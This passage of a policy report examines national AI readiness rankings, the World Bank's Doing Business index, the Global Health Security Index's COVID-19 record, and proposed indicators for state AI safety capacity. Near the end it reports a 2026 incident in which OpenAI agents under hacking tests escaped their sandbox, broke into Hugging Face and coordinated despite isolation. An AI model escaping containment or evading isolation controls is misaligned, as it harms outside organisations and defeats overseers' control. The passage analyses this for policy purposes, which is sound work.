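Vietnam's case is less clear because its government did not say how it would measure success. *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application through 2030* (2021), from the Ministry of Science and Technology, promised a place in the "top 4 countries in the ASEAN region and top 50 countries in the world" for AI research, development and application. The interim target for 2025 was the top five in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and the top 60 in the world.

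The Oxford index became the obvious measure anyway. *Vietnamese government ranked 39th in AI readiness*, from the national radio broadcaster VOV, reports the index result alongside the top-50 target. VnExpress' *Vietnam climbs 14 places in AI readiness ranking* had earlier reported that an official at the ministry attributed a 14-place rise in the index to the strategy's publication. If he was right, publishing the strategy helped to meet the target it set.

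In a draft of the next strategy, the ministry proposed that Việt Nam reach the top three in Southeast Asia and the top 30 worldwide in the Government AI Readiness Index by 2030, according to Việt Nam News' *AI expected to contribute 6% of Việt Nam's GDP by 2030*. The draft also called for AI patent filings to grow by 16% to 18% a year, which would nearly double them in four years. This looks like the chase for patents that Levy Yeyati describes, but the ministry also wanted 8% to 10% of granted patents to reach commercial use, a target that worthless patents would not meet.

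The government approved the final strategy on August 28, 2026. Two official summaries, Kim Loan's *Gov't approves National AI Strategy* (2026) and the State Bank of Vietnam's *Việt Nam hướng đến nhóm 10 quốc gia dẫn đầu châu Á* (2026), give the goals as the top three in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030 and the top ten in Asia by 2045. Neither summary mentions Oxford Insights, so the final strategy seems to have dropped the index or at least made it less prominent.

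Vietnam's recent policy, unlike Uzbekistan's plan, contains concrete safety measures. One of the strategy's nine pillars is safe and trustworthy AI. The government also plans a platform for evaluating Vietnamese-language models, and the draft proposed testing them for safety as well as for accuracy, bias and cultural fit. The platform will add to the country's evaluation capacity if the government gives it skilled staff and access to models before release.

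The ministry has already launched an online portal for reporting serious AI incidents, registering AI systems, classifying their risk and publishing violations, according to VNA's *Vietnam targets top-three ASEAN ranking in AI by 2030* (2026). The portal adds to the country's incident response if someone investigates the reports.

The ministry says it built the portal to support Vietnam's AI Law, and there is no sign that it hoped to gain places in a ranking. It could not have expected to gain many, because Oxford Insights' index has at most a weak proxy for incident response and Vietnam's Governance score was already high while the law was still a draft. Vietnam has a rank target and has built some safety capacity, but the target doesn't appear to be the reason it did so.

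### Rankings as publicity

Many governments that publicise their ranks may not let them influence policy at all. When Ukraine rose 14 places in the 2025 edition, its Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated the result in *+14 spots in a year* (2025) and also stressed the defence industry's role in developing the country's AI. A country at war has reasons to invest in AI that are unrelated to its rank.

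Neighbouring countries also use the rankings to compare themselves. After the 2024 edition, Uzbekistan announced that it was first in Central Asia. A year later, The Astana Times reported that Kazakhstan led the region, in 60th place to Uzbekistan's 62nd. This rivalry might push both governments to do more, or only to publicise themselves more.

Governments can choose which ranking to quote because the rankings disagree. Levy Yeyati compared five of them and found an average correlation of only 0.47. The Oxford and IMF indices had a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation between Stanford's ranking and the Global Index on Responsible AI was −0.44, so countries that did well in one tended to do badly in the other. India's best and worst ranks across seven indices were 61 places apart, compared with four for the United States. These differences partly reflect which countries each index covers.

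In July 2025 Malaysia's digital minister said that a forthcoming action plan would set clear targets for improving the country's standing in global AI rankings, according to The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025). He cited Malaysia's rank of 24th out of 193 countries in the Oxford index, which is in the top eighth, and 26th out of 36 in Stanford's, which is in the bottom third. Because a country's standing can differ this much between indices, a government that wanted an easy success could choose the index on which its target would be easiest to meet.

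Vietnam's government told a meeting of Asian ministers in September 2025 that the country ranked third in the world for trust in AI and fifth for acceptance of it, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Vietnam makes major strides in AI development* (2025). These ranks measure public attitudes to AI, so they would not fall if the systems people trust were unsafe.

A bad rank can also prompt a policy, which goes further than publicity but stops short of a formal target. Digital Watch's *Côte d'Ivoire's national strategy for AI* (2024) describes the strategy as a response to the country's 138th place in the Oxford index. The rank may have given the government its reason to act, or only a convenient justification for a strategy it already wanted.

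Researchers can reinforce the rankings' influence by treating scores as results. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (2026) compares the goals of eleven Arab strategies with what the countries have achieved, which it measures using the IMF's index. The index has no indicator of AI regulators, testers or incident teams, so a government that kept a promise to create an incident team would look no more successful in such a comparison than one that broke the same promise.

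### What happened with Doing Business

None of these cases shows what a government would have done if nobody had ranked it. The best evidence comes from outside AI, from the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) studied the index's influence.

The World Bank published its first Doing Business data in 2003 but didn't rank all the countries it covered until two years later. If governments had been responding only to the information, the ranking would have given them no reason to respond more strongly. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons used media coverage and data on regulation to show that states did respond to being ranked in public, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracies to improve their position.

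An experiment with American portfolio managers tested whether a country's rank influences how investors see it. This matters because governments may pursue a better rank hoping to attract investment. But the experiment recorded only what investors think of a country, and they may still put their money elsewhere.

The third part of their evidence is a case study of India, whose government ran a campaign across several ministries to reach the top 50 of the ranking and created a similar ranking of Indian states. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 77th in the 2019 edition and 63rd in the 2020 edition.

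This evidence is much stronger than anything available for AI, but weaker than a controlled trial. The Bank began ranking most countries at the same time, which left no comparable group of unranked countries, so other worldwide changes in those years could explain some of the reforms. A better rank also doesn't prove that businesses were better off, because a government can shorten the official procedure for registering a company while its officials still take months to register one.

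The World Bank suspended the ranking in August 2020 because of irregularities in the data for two editions, and never resumed it. The Bank's own review concluded that the errors had raised China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition they had raised Saudi Arabia from 63rd to 62nd but lowered Azerbaijan from 28th to 34th.

The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior officials. Some of those officials rejected the findings. The firm also described a conflict of interest, because the Bank sold governments advice on improving their results while scoring them. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021.

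### What carries over to AI

Uzbekistan's government, like India's, named a ranking, chose a target place in it and assigned work to several ministries. Oxford Insights' programme in Uzbekistan also involves a similar overlap between advising and scoring, though there is no evidence of manipulation there. Outsiders would find it difficult to detect manipulation from the ranks alone, because routine corrections can cause changes of similar size. China's improper gain was seven places, and Oxford Insights' routine correction in January 2026 raised the Philippines by six.

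The effect is probably weaker for AI rankings. Doing Business carried the World Bank's name, and Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that it dominated the market for business-climate indicators. A government with a bad rank could not easily point to a rival index that ranked it higher. There are at least nine AI indices, most from much less powerful organisations, and a minister can choose among them, as Malaysia's could.

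Doing Business also differed from AI rankings in that it counted things a government could change by decree, such as the number of steps needed to register a company. Governments cannot decree more patents, better researchers or a large AI company, but they can publish a strategy or a set of ethical guidelines within months. If they respond to AI rankings as they did to Doing Business, the response should be strongest where the indices count documents.

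Uzbekistan's scores fit this prediction: about 80 on the two pillars that reward documents, and less than 50 on infrastructure, industry and resilience. But this is only one country, and a lower-middle-income state would probably be stronger on policy documents than on computing power even if no one ranked it. A better test would compare countries before and after an index maker added or removed an indicator. Oxford Insights' 2025 redesign makes this possible because it added the Resilience pillar. If countries start joining the network of safety institutes faster than before, and those with rank targets do so fastest, the index probably influenced them.

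### Whether a ranking could favour safety

The same mechanism could promote safety if the rankings counted it. Oxford Insights rewards ethical principles for AI, and Uzbekistan produced an ethical framework in a programme that its government credits with a better rank. This is the closest to a documented case, and it supports the idea that governments supply what an index counts, which here was a document. No government is known to have hired AI testers or opened an incident channel to climb a ranking.

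A target like Uzbekistan's also gives the index maker unusual influence. The target depends on whatever Oxford Insights publishes under the index's name, and the company has redesigned the index since the president set the target in 2024.

If Oxford Insights raised the weight of Resilience from 10% to 25%, a 20-point gain on that pillar would add five points to Uzbekistan's total instead of two. The minister accountable for the target would then have a strong reason to ask for a safety budget, and the government would not have to amend the strategy. But if the extra points came from having a safety institute and belonging to the international network, the cheapest way to earn them would be to found an institute with five employees and apply for membership.

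## The Global Health Security Index: a preparedness score tested by COVID-19

Adding safety to a ranking helps only if the score reflects how a country would cope in an emergency. No emergency has yet tested an AI index this way, but COVID-19 tested a public health index. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their capacity to deal with epidemics, appeared in October 2019, about two months before the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the first COVID-19 cases in China. The United States ranked first and Britain second. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reports that by mid-May 2020, Britain had recorded 495 COVID-19 deaths per million people and the United States 260. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had recorded four.

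### What the index measured

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made the index with researchers from the Economist Intelligence Unit. Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues (2019), in *Global Health Security Index*, scored 195 countries on 140 questions in six categories. Abbey and colleagues list the results:

| Category | What it covers | United States | Britain | New Zealand |
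|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keeping dangerous germs from emerging or escaping | 83.1 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| Detection and reporting | Laboratories, surveillance, epidemiologists | 98.2 | 87.3 | 36.7 |
| Rapid response | Emergency plans, exercises, public communication | 79.7 | 91.9 | 58.1 |
| Health system | Treating the sick, protecting health workers | 73.8 | 59.8 | 45.2 |
| International norms | Commitments, financing, sharing of data | 85.3 | 81.2 | 59.4 |
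| Risk environment | Political stability, public confidence, infrastructure | 78.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Overall score and rank | | 83.5 (1st) | 77.9 (2nd) | 54.0 (35th) |

The Netherlands, Australia and Canada followed Britain, with scores between 75 and 76. The average for all countries was 40.2, and Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic.

The researchers used only published information. They sent each government its data to check, but only 16 replied. Several questions were about whether a government had recently tested a capacity in an exercise or a real event. None of the AI indices appears to include questions like these.

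### The first tests pointed the wrong way

Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 OECD countries by their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020, and averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands last. Countries with better preparedness ranks tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.41. Australia and South Korea were exceptions, ranking high on both preparedness and performance.

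This measure of performance was rough. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which would mean that more people recovered than fell ill. Britain's was 0.45%, which suggests that the country hardly recorded recoveries.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) tested whether better-prepared countries found their first COVID-19 case sooner, using the 26 countries that had reported cases imported from China by 20 February 2020. The volume of air travel from infected Chinese cities largely explained the timing, and the preparedness score added very little to the explanation.

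Haider and colleagues also compared the scores with deaths per million up to 1 July. Countries with higher scores had somewhat more recorded deaths (a correlation of 0.31), but the score had no clear effect once the team allowed for other differences. Age did have a clear effect, with each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

The relationship between index scores and COVID-19 death rates also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and Britain over a longer period. In May 2020, higher scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 the correlation was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with lower death rates.

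### Why age and missing deaths change the answer

Rich countries tend to score well on preparedness. They also have many old people, whom COVID-19 was far more likely to kill, and doctors who can identify the cause of death. Both raise their official death tolls.

To correct for missing diagnoses, researchers use excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would expect in normal times. To correct for age, they can use a comparative mortality ratio:

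comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group died at a reference country's rate

Two hypothetical countries have a million people each. In the reference country, COVID-19 killed 10 in every 1,000 people aged 65 or over and 0.5 in every 1,000 younger people.

| | Country E | Country F |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 or over | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Younger people | 800,000 | 950,000 |
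| Excess deaths | 1,920 | 1,950 |
| Share that doctors record as COVID-19 | 95% | 20% |
| Official COVID-19 deaths | 1,824 | 390 |
| Expected deaths at the reference rates | 2,400 | 975 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Official COVID-19 deaths were nearly five times as high in E as in F, but excess deaths were equal. After adjusting for age, E had fewer deaths than expected for its population, while F had twice as many as expected.

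Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected excess deaths for age in 183 countries, using the United States as the reference. They took excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. Before the age correction, preparedness scores had almost no relationship with excess deaths (a correlation of 0.11). After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower ratios. With national income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

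The team used the index's 2021 edition, whose scores could already reflect what governments had learned from the pandemic. But the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the effect of correcting for missing deaths and for age separately. It compares countries 300 days after their first case, again with income held constant. A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. It was associated with 7% fewer deaths after correcting for missing deaths, and 10% fewer after also correcting for age. Even the last figure is only borderline statistically significant.

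### How strong the corrected evidence is

The result depends on the source of the death estimates. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's figures with those of WHO or The Economist, the relationship disappeared. For countries with preparedness scores below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. If country F's excess deaths were 975, half the figure in the table, its ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.0. If they were 650, a third of the figure in the table, the ratio would fall to 0.67, and F would look better than E.

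Ledesma and colleagues defend IHME's higher figures by arguing that the other two estimates seem to rely more on reported deaths, which are badly incomplete in many poor countries. A study in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. The argument is reasonable, but all three groups must model deaths in countries with poor records, so nobody can check directly which estimate is right. Ledesma's team also had an interest in the answer, since it included a co-leader of the index and several staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

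Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, made similar corrections for 177 countries and still found no meaningful relationship. They also started from IHME's data, so the source of the death data does not explain the disagreement. They separately examined how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. Total deaths depend on both, so preparedness might have had a small effect on each that was detectable only in the total. They also adjusted for more differences between countries, including obesity, smoking and air pollution.

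Part of the apparent benefit may come from wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024, links higher scores with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Among advanced economies alone, or emerging economies alone, the relationship was not statistically significant in most years, though smaller groups make any effect harder to detect.

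According to PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, higher scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality in non-island countries but not in island states. Islands could keep the virus out by closing their borders, an advantage the index barely captured.

Together, the corrected studies refute the early claim that better-prepared countries did worse, but they provide much weaker support for the claim that those countries did better. Even Ledesma and colleagues' correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries.

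### Having a capacity and using it

The index's makers responded to the American death toll in April 2020 on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* blog, writing that "capacity alone is insufficient if that capacity isn't fully leveraged". They pointed out that the United States ranked 175th out of 195 on access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. The index also used national information, so it did not cover how individual states tested people and reported results.

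The warnings were thus in the data, but high scores elsewhere, such as for laboratories, outweighed them in the average.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Methodology* for its 2026 index of African countries says the 2019 Global Health Security Index gave too little weight to the health system and the risk environment, which both proved very important. Since 2021 all six categories have counted equally. But equal weights would have barely changed the leaders' 2019 scores. The United States would have scored 83.1 instead of 83.5 and the United Kingdom 77.2 instead of 77.9. New Zealand would have risen only from 54.0 to 55.3.

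The index lacked information about the decisions governments would make during the pandemic, which researchers could not have found in government documents in 2019. Among 57 high-income countries, the United States had the 41st-lowest comparative mortality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this poor result to states that followed different strategies, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. New Zealand had one of the lowest ratios, which they attribute to strong leadership, quick approval of new tools, and communication that won public support.

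Public trust also affects whether a capacity works, since a quarantine works only if people keep to it. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections where people trusted their government and, especially, each other. If trust caused the difference, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. These estimates are speculative, because countries with high trust also tend to have less corruption and inequality.

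The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that its indices describe existing capacities and should not be used to predict outcomes, which also depend on political decisions, the type of disease and chance. That is fair, since one pandemic is not enough to show whether a laboratory will help in the next. But nobody could check whether a score was valid if no outcome could ever be evidence against it. A better test would compare scores with narrower results that depend more directly on the capacity, such as how quickly a country's laboratories could process tests for a new virus.

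### Sending experts to look

WHO uses another method, the Joint External Evaluation. WHO member states already had to assess their own capacities every year, but many did not respond adequately at first. WHO therefore introduced external evaluation in 2016, according to *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*. Countries volunteer for the evaluation and begin by scoring themselves. A team of outside experts then visits, reviews the evidence with officials and agrees on the scores with them. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity* (Guyo, Berta and colleagues, 2022) reports that South Sudan's evaluation took five days in October 2017.

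The experts score each indicator from 1 to 5, and a country must demonstrate capacity to get a 4. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* covers 55 countries, whose median score was below 4 on 43 of the 48 indicators. WHO revised the evaluation in 2022 to cover gaps that COVID-19 had exposed, and it now has 56 indicators.

Scores based on outside experts' visits did not predict COVID-19 deaths any better than scores based on desk research. Haider and colleagues found that neither score had a clear effect on death rates after adjusting for age and other differences between countries. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82, so they ranked countries in much the same order.

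That agreement is some reassurance about the documents, but it doesn't show that the scores based on them are at the right level. If those scores were 20 points too high for every country, the order and the correlation would stay the same. The scores from the visits may also be too high, because the experts agree on them with the officials whose work they are judging.

The evaluation may be more informative about ordinary outbreaks. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* reports that, across 96 countries, higher scores were associated with lower mortality from other infectious diseases but had limited value for predicting COVID-19 deaths. Wealth could also explain some of this association.

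WHO designed the evaluation to help countries find their weaknesses and track their own progress. Bollyky and colleagues report that more than 100 countries have taken part and over 60 have drawn up action plans. Haider and colleagues note that politicians nevertheless compare their scores with those of neighbours and rivals. A government that expects such comparisons has less reason to show the experts its weaknesses.

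Exercises can reveal things that documents and interviews don't. The Nuclear Threat Initiative acknowledges that public sources don't show how long a government usually takes to respond after it identifies an emergency. The organisers of an exercise can invent an outbreak, send the first report to a hospital and time how long the report takes to reach someone with the authority to act. They could time the reporting of an imaginary AI failure in the same way.

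The COVID-19 data so far offer little direct evidence that exercises help. Ledesma and colleagues found only a weak, statistically non-significant correlation (−0.12) between the index's indicator for exercising response plans and the comparative mortality ratio. But that indicator relies on public evidence that exercises took place, which is a poor guide to how well officials performed. A useful score would record their performance, including how long they took and whether they fixed the faults before the next exercise. Even then, it could not show whether a minister would close an airport when doing so was expensive and unpopular.

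## What an indicator that includes safety would require

The makers of AI rankings haven't agreed that safety belongs in their rankings, and how they should measure it depends partly on whether it does. By contrast, nobody disputed that a health security index should measure preparedness.

### Whether safety belongs in a competitiveness index

The case for leaving safety out is that a score should measure one thing. Adding points for staff who test AI systems or for the power to stop a release does not help an investor who wants to know where AI companies thrive, because a total of 60 could mean either a strong industry without safeguards or a moderate one with them.

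This argument is convincing for a ranking that measures only what its name says, such as one of AI investment. It is much weaker for Stanford's tool, which already mixes patents with laws, gender balance and the mood on social media, or for Oxford Insights' ranking, which assesses how well governments can use AI to benefit the public. Governments also combine safety with economic aims. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents a single package to spread the benefits of AI, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats. A minister could not use a competitiveness ranking to judge whether that package protects the country.

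A separate safety index avoids mixing safety with other concepts. Its makers can ask fewer countries more probing questions, and a country's investment cannot offset the lack of a testing team in its score. The Global Index for AI Safety from Beijing shows that such an index is feasible. But a separate index will change little if governments that seek higher rankings, such as Uzbekistan's, ignore it.

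Levy Yeyati proposes a middle course in which every country gets a baseline score on six pillars (governance, innovation, infrastructure, skills, inclusion and adoption) and each government chooses extra tracks that suit its priorities. None of his four tracks is about safety. The nearest, social resilience, covers workers' adaptability, inclusion and rights. An index maker could easily add a safety track, but a government with no testers could choose a different one, so safety would have to be part of the compulsory baseline.

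The remaining option, probably the best for most makers, is to print a capability score and a safety score side by side, each with its own rank. Each score then measures one thing, and people who look up the competitiveness ranking also see the safety result. Newspapers may still report only the more familiar capability score, but an opposition politician could quote the safety score, which is impossible when the maker publishes only a total.

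Any of these designs needs a narrow definition of safety. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that some American Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and that Britain's institute announced it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A maker who included bias and misinformation in the safety score would lose part of the audience. The four parts of safety capacity avoid most of this dispute, though a government that thinks regulation slows innovation will object to points for the power to stop a release. The maker can answer that the score records whether the power exists, and that a government can hold an emergency power for years without using it.

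### How the method of combining scores changes the winner

Some index makers will still want a single total. In an invented example, country A scores 90 on capability and 10 on safety, while country B scores 60 and 50. Stanford's 2024 edition gave its Responsible AI pillar a weight of 5.71%. If safety has that weight and capability has the rest, A's total is 0.9429 × 90 + 0.0571 × 10, or about 85.

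The geometric mean is another way to average. With equal weights, it is the square root of the product:

total = √(capability × safety)

| Method | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, safety at 5.71% | 85 | 59 |
| Ordinary average, equal weights | 50 | 55 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 30 | 55 |
| Geometric mean, safety at 5.71% | 79 | 59 |

The geometric mean penalizes uneven scores, so B's lead grows from 5 points to 25. A still leads when safety has a tiny weight, as the last row shows. For B to catch up with A, safety needs about 20% of the weight with a geometric mean, compared with about 43% with an ordinary average.

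The choice also affects how much a government gains by improving each score. Suppose A can add ten points to either one. Under an ordinary average with equal weights, its total rises by five points either way. Under the geometric mean, adding ten points to capability raises the total from 30 to 32, while adding ten to safety raises it to 42.

However, the geometric mean magnifies errors at the bottom of the scale, where the data are worst. If A's safety score were 1, its total would be 9, and if it were 4, its total would be 19. A safety score of zero makes the total zero, no matter how strong the country's industry is. The indicator's makers can set a minimum score, such as 5, but they have to choose that number too.

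The same choice arises within the safety score. A country with full marks on three parts and zero for authority to act would score 75 with an arithmetic mean and zero with a geometric mean. The zero better reflects the country's capacity in an emergency that requires a shutdown, but it gives no credit for the testing the country can do the rest of the time. Publishing all four part scores and highlighting the lowest would give readers more information than either total.

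### Eleven indicators and how to score them

A maker could measure the four parts with eleven indicators, each scored from 0 to 3. A country's score for a part would be its points as a percentage of the maximum. The thresholds below are proposals, and a maker should test them on a few countries before publishing.

Evaluation capacity needs four indicators:

| Indicator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
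| Technical staff of the state's testing body | None | 1 to 24 | 25 to 99 | 100 or more |
| Its yearly budget | None | Under £10 million | £10 million to under £50 million | £50 million or more |
| Its computing power | None | Occasional rental | Guaranteed access | Enough to repeat the most expensive tests |
| Its access to models before release | None | Occasional, or from one developer | Regular, from several leading developers by agreement | A legal right |

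Ministry accounts and annual reports can supply the staff and budget figures. Test reports can supply the rest if they state which model the testers had, for how long, and how much computing power they used. Computing power matters because a test that uses little of it can miss what a model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute advises readers always to interpret a cyber risk result in light of the computing budget behind it, because "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

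A government could inflate the staff count by moving cybersecurity officers into a unit with "AI testing" in its name. The ranking's maker would expose this by also asking which models the unit had tested in the past year. Access is also easy to exaggerate, because a developer that hands over a model two days before its release has technically given pre-release access. The testers should therefore report how many working days they had with the model.

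Incident response takes three:

| Indicator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report incidents | None | Only after death, injury or catastrophe | Also near misses and losses of control, including during tests | Level 2, with penalties and public summaries |
| Body that receives reports | None | An office or online portal | A team that investigates | A team that also publishes its findings |
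| Rehearsed response | None | A written plan | An exercise within two years | Published response times, and a repeat to check that officials fixed the faults |

The sources are statutes, the receiving body's annual reports and accounts of exercises. Legislators could game the reporting duty by setting its threshold so high that companies hardly ever have to report, so the scale depends on what the duty covers. A country where reports go to an inbox that nobody reads would earn one point. Two points should require the receiving body to publish how many reports it received and how quickly it opened investigations, but the number of reports should not affect the score.

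Officials can also rehearse an emergency they know they can handle. An outside body should therefore write the scenario, keep it secret until the day of the exercise, and measure how long the response takes. The health index recorded only whether exercises took place, and researchers learned little from it.

For safety research, the maker would count money and people:

| Indicator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
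|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding per year | None | Under £5 million | £5 million to £50 million | Over £50 million |
| People who work mainly on safety research | None | Under 50 | 50 to 499 | 500 or more |

Public grant databases list most of the funding, and a survey of universities, companies and institutes could count the people. Deciding which work counts as safety research is harder. The AI Security Institute's research areas suggest a boundary. Its work on alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned) is clearly safety research. Its tests of how much a model helps cyberattackers belong under evaluation capacity, and the indicator's maker should not count the same staff in both categories.

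The easiest way to game this part is to relabel existing grants as safety work. Suppose a government claims £60 million a year in safety grants. The ranking's maker could give two outside researchers a random sample of the grants with the government's labels removed. If the researchers rejected 60% of the sample by value, the maker would credit the country with £24 million, and its score would fall from 3 to 2.

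Authority to act takes two indicators, which lawyers would score from statutes and court records:

| Indicator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand information | None | General powers, such as a subpoena | A power specific to AI, with deadlines and penalties | Level 2, plus the right to examine the model |
| Power to stop a release | None | Only by asking a court | An official can order a withdrawal | An official can also delay a release beforehand |

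A parliament can grant the power to stop AI products but leave the office that should use it unstaffed. The indicator's maker should therefore ask which official would sign an order to stop a product and how many staff would prepare it. The indicator should not award points for each order, because officials could then raise the country's score by stopping harmless products.

### A check against the Hugging Face break-in

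In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents to a closed environment. The aftermath is a way to check the indicators, because it shows who learned of the incident, who investigated it and who could do anything about it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but California's law SB 53 didn't require it to report the break-in. The law normally gives the largest developers 15 days to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident. KQED explains that an incident counts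 only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even if OpenAI had reported the break-in to the state, the report would not have been public.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials confirmed the break-in fell below the threshold. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, before signing this narrower one. Wiener told KQED soon after the incident that he still considered the law strong, but by September he was saying the governor should have signed the original bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that even OpenAI wanted a tougher law.

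The indicator works well on this point. California would score 1 for its reporting duty, because a 2 requires the duty to cover near misses and losses of control during tests. An official who had seen that score in June would have known that the state might never hear of an incident like this one.

Private organisations conducted the published outside investigation. A small team from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. According to the summary of their account in InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to coordinate. OpenAI commissioned the investigation and published its own findings on the same day as the team's, in August. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms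 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some facts remained undisclosed.

Six days at the invitation of the company under investigation is better than nothing, but METR wants much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A private group can only ask for this access, but a state body that scores 3 for the power to demand information could insist on examining the model.

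Governments then sought information using their existing general powers. Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California went further and issued a subpoena (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A public interest law group took OpenAI to court in September, before any state had sued over the break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

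California filed its own lawsuit on November 16, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. The company also says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major lab has found.

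The case shows why a subpoena earns only one point. California used one to demand answers, but if the complaint is right, the state still hasn't received them. The penalties are also modest, since California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by one defendant, the penalty would be $200,000. The court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the money.

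The figure of 80 is also nearly twice the 44 incidents that METR had documented across the major developers, according to The Decoder. The two counts may use different definitions, but the comparison suggests that the public knows about only a small part of what happens inside the companies. When KQED wrote about the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed containment failures. Others may have had failures that they did not disclose.

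The incident also exposes a gap in the proposed list. The harm came from an internal test, and one of the models involved was still unreleased. A power to stop releases would not have applied, and a state tester with early access might have received the model only after the attack. The top level for both indicators should therefore also require coverage of models that a company uses only internally. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, compared OpenAI with a Californian lettuce producer that stopped sales while the federal food regulator investigated a disease outbreak. The equivalent for OpenAI would have been to suspend similar tests until investigators had finished.

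### Scores for Britain, the United States and Vietnam

National safety institutes differ too much to compare by asking only whether a country has one. Japan, Canada and South Korea followed Britain and the United States in planning institutes, and the international network formed in 2024 also included Australia, France and the European Union, according to Kraus. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its duties now include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

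Britain publishes enough to fill in much of the first part. The AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, although it shares them with other users and does not state how much it gets.

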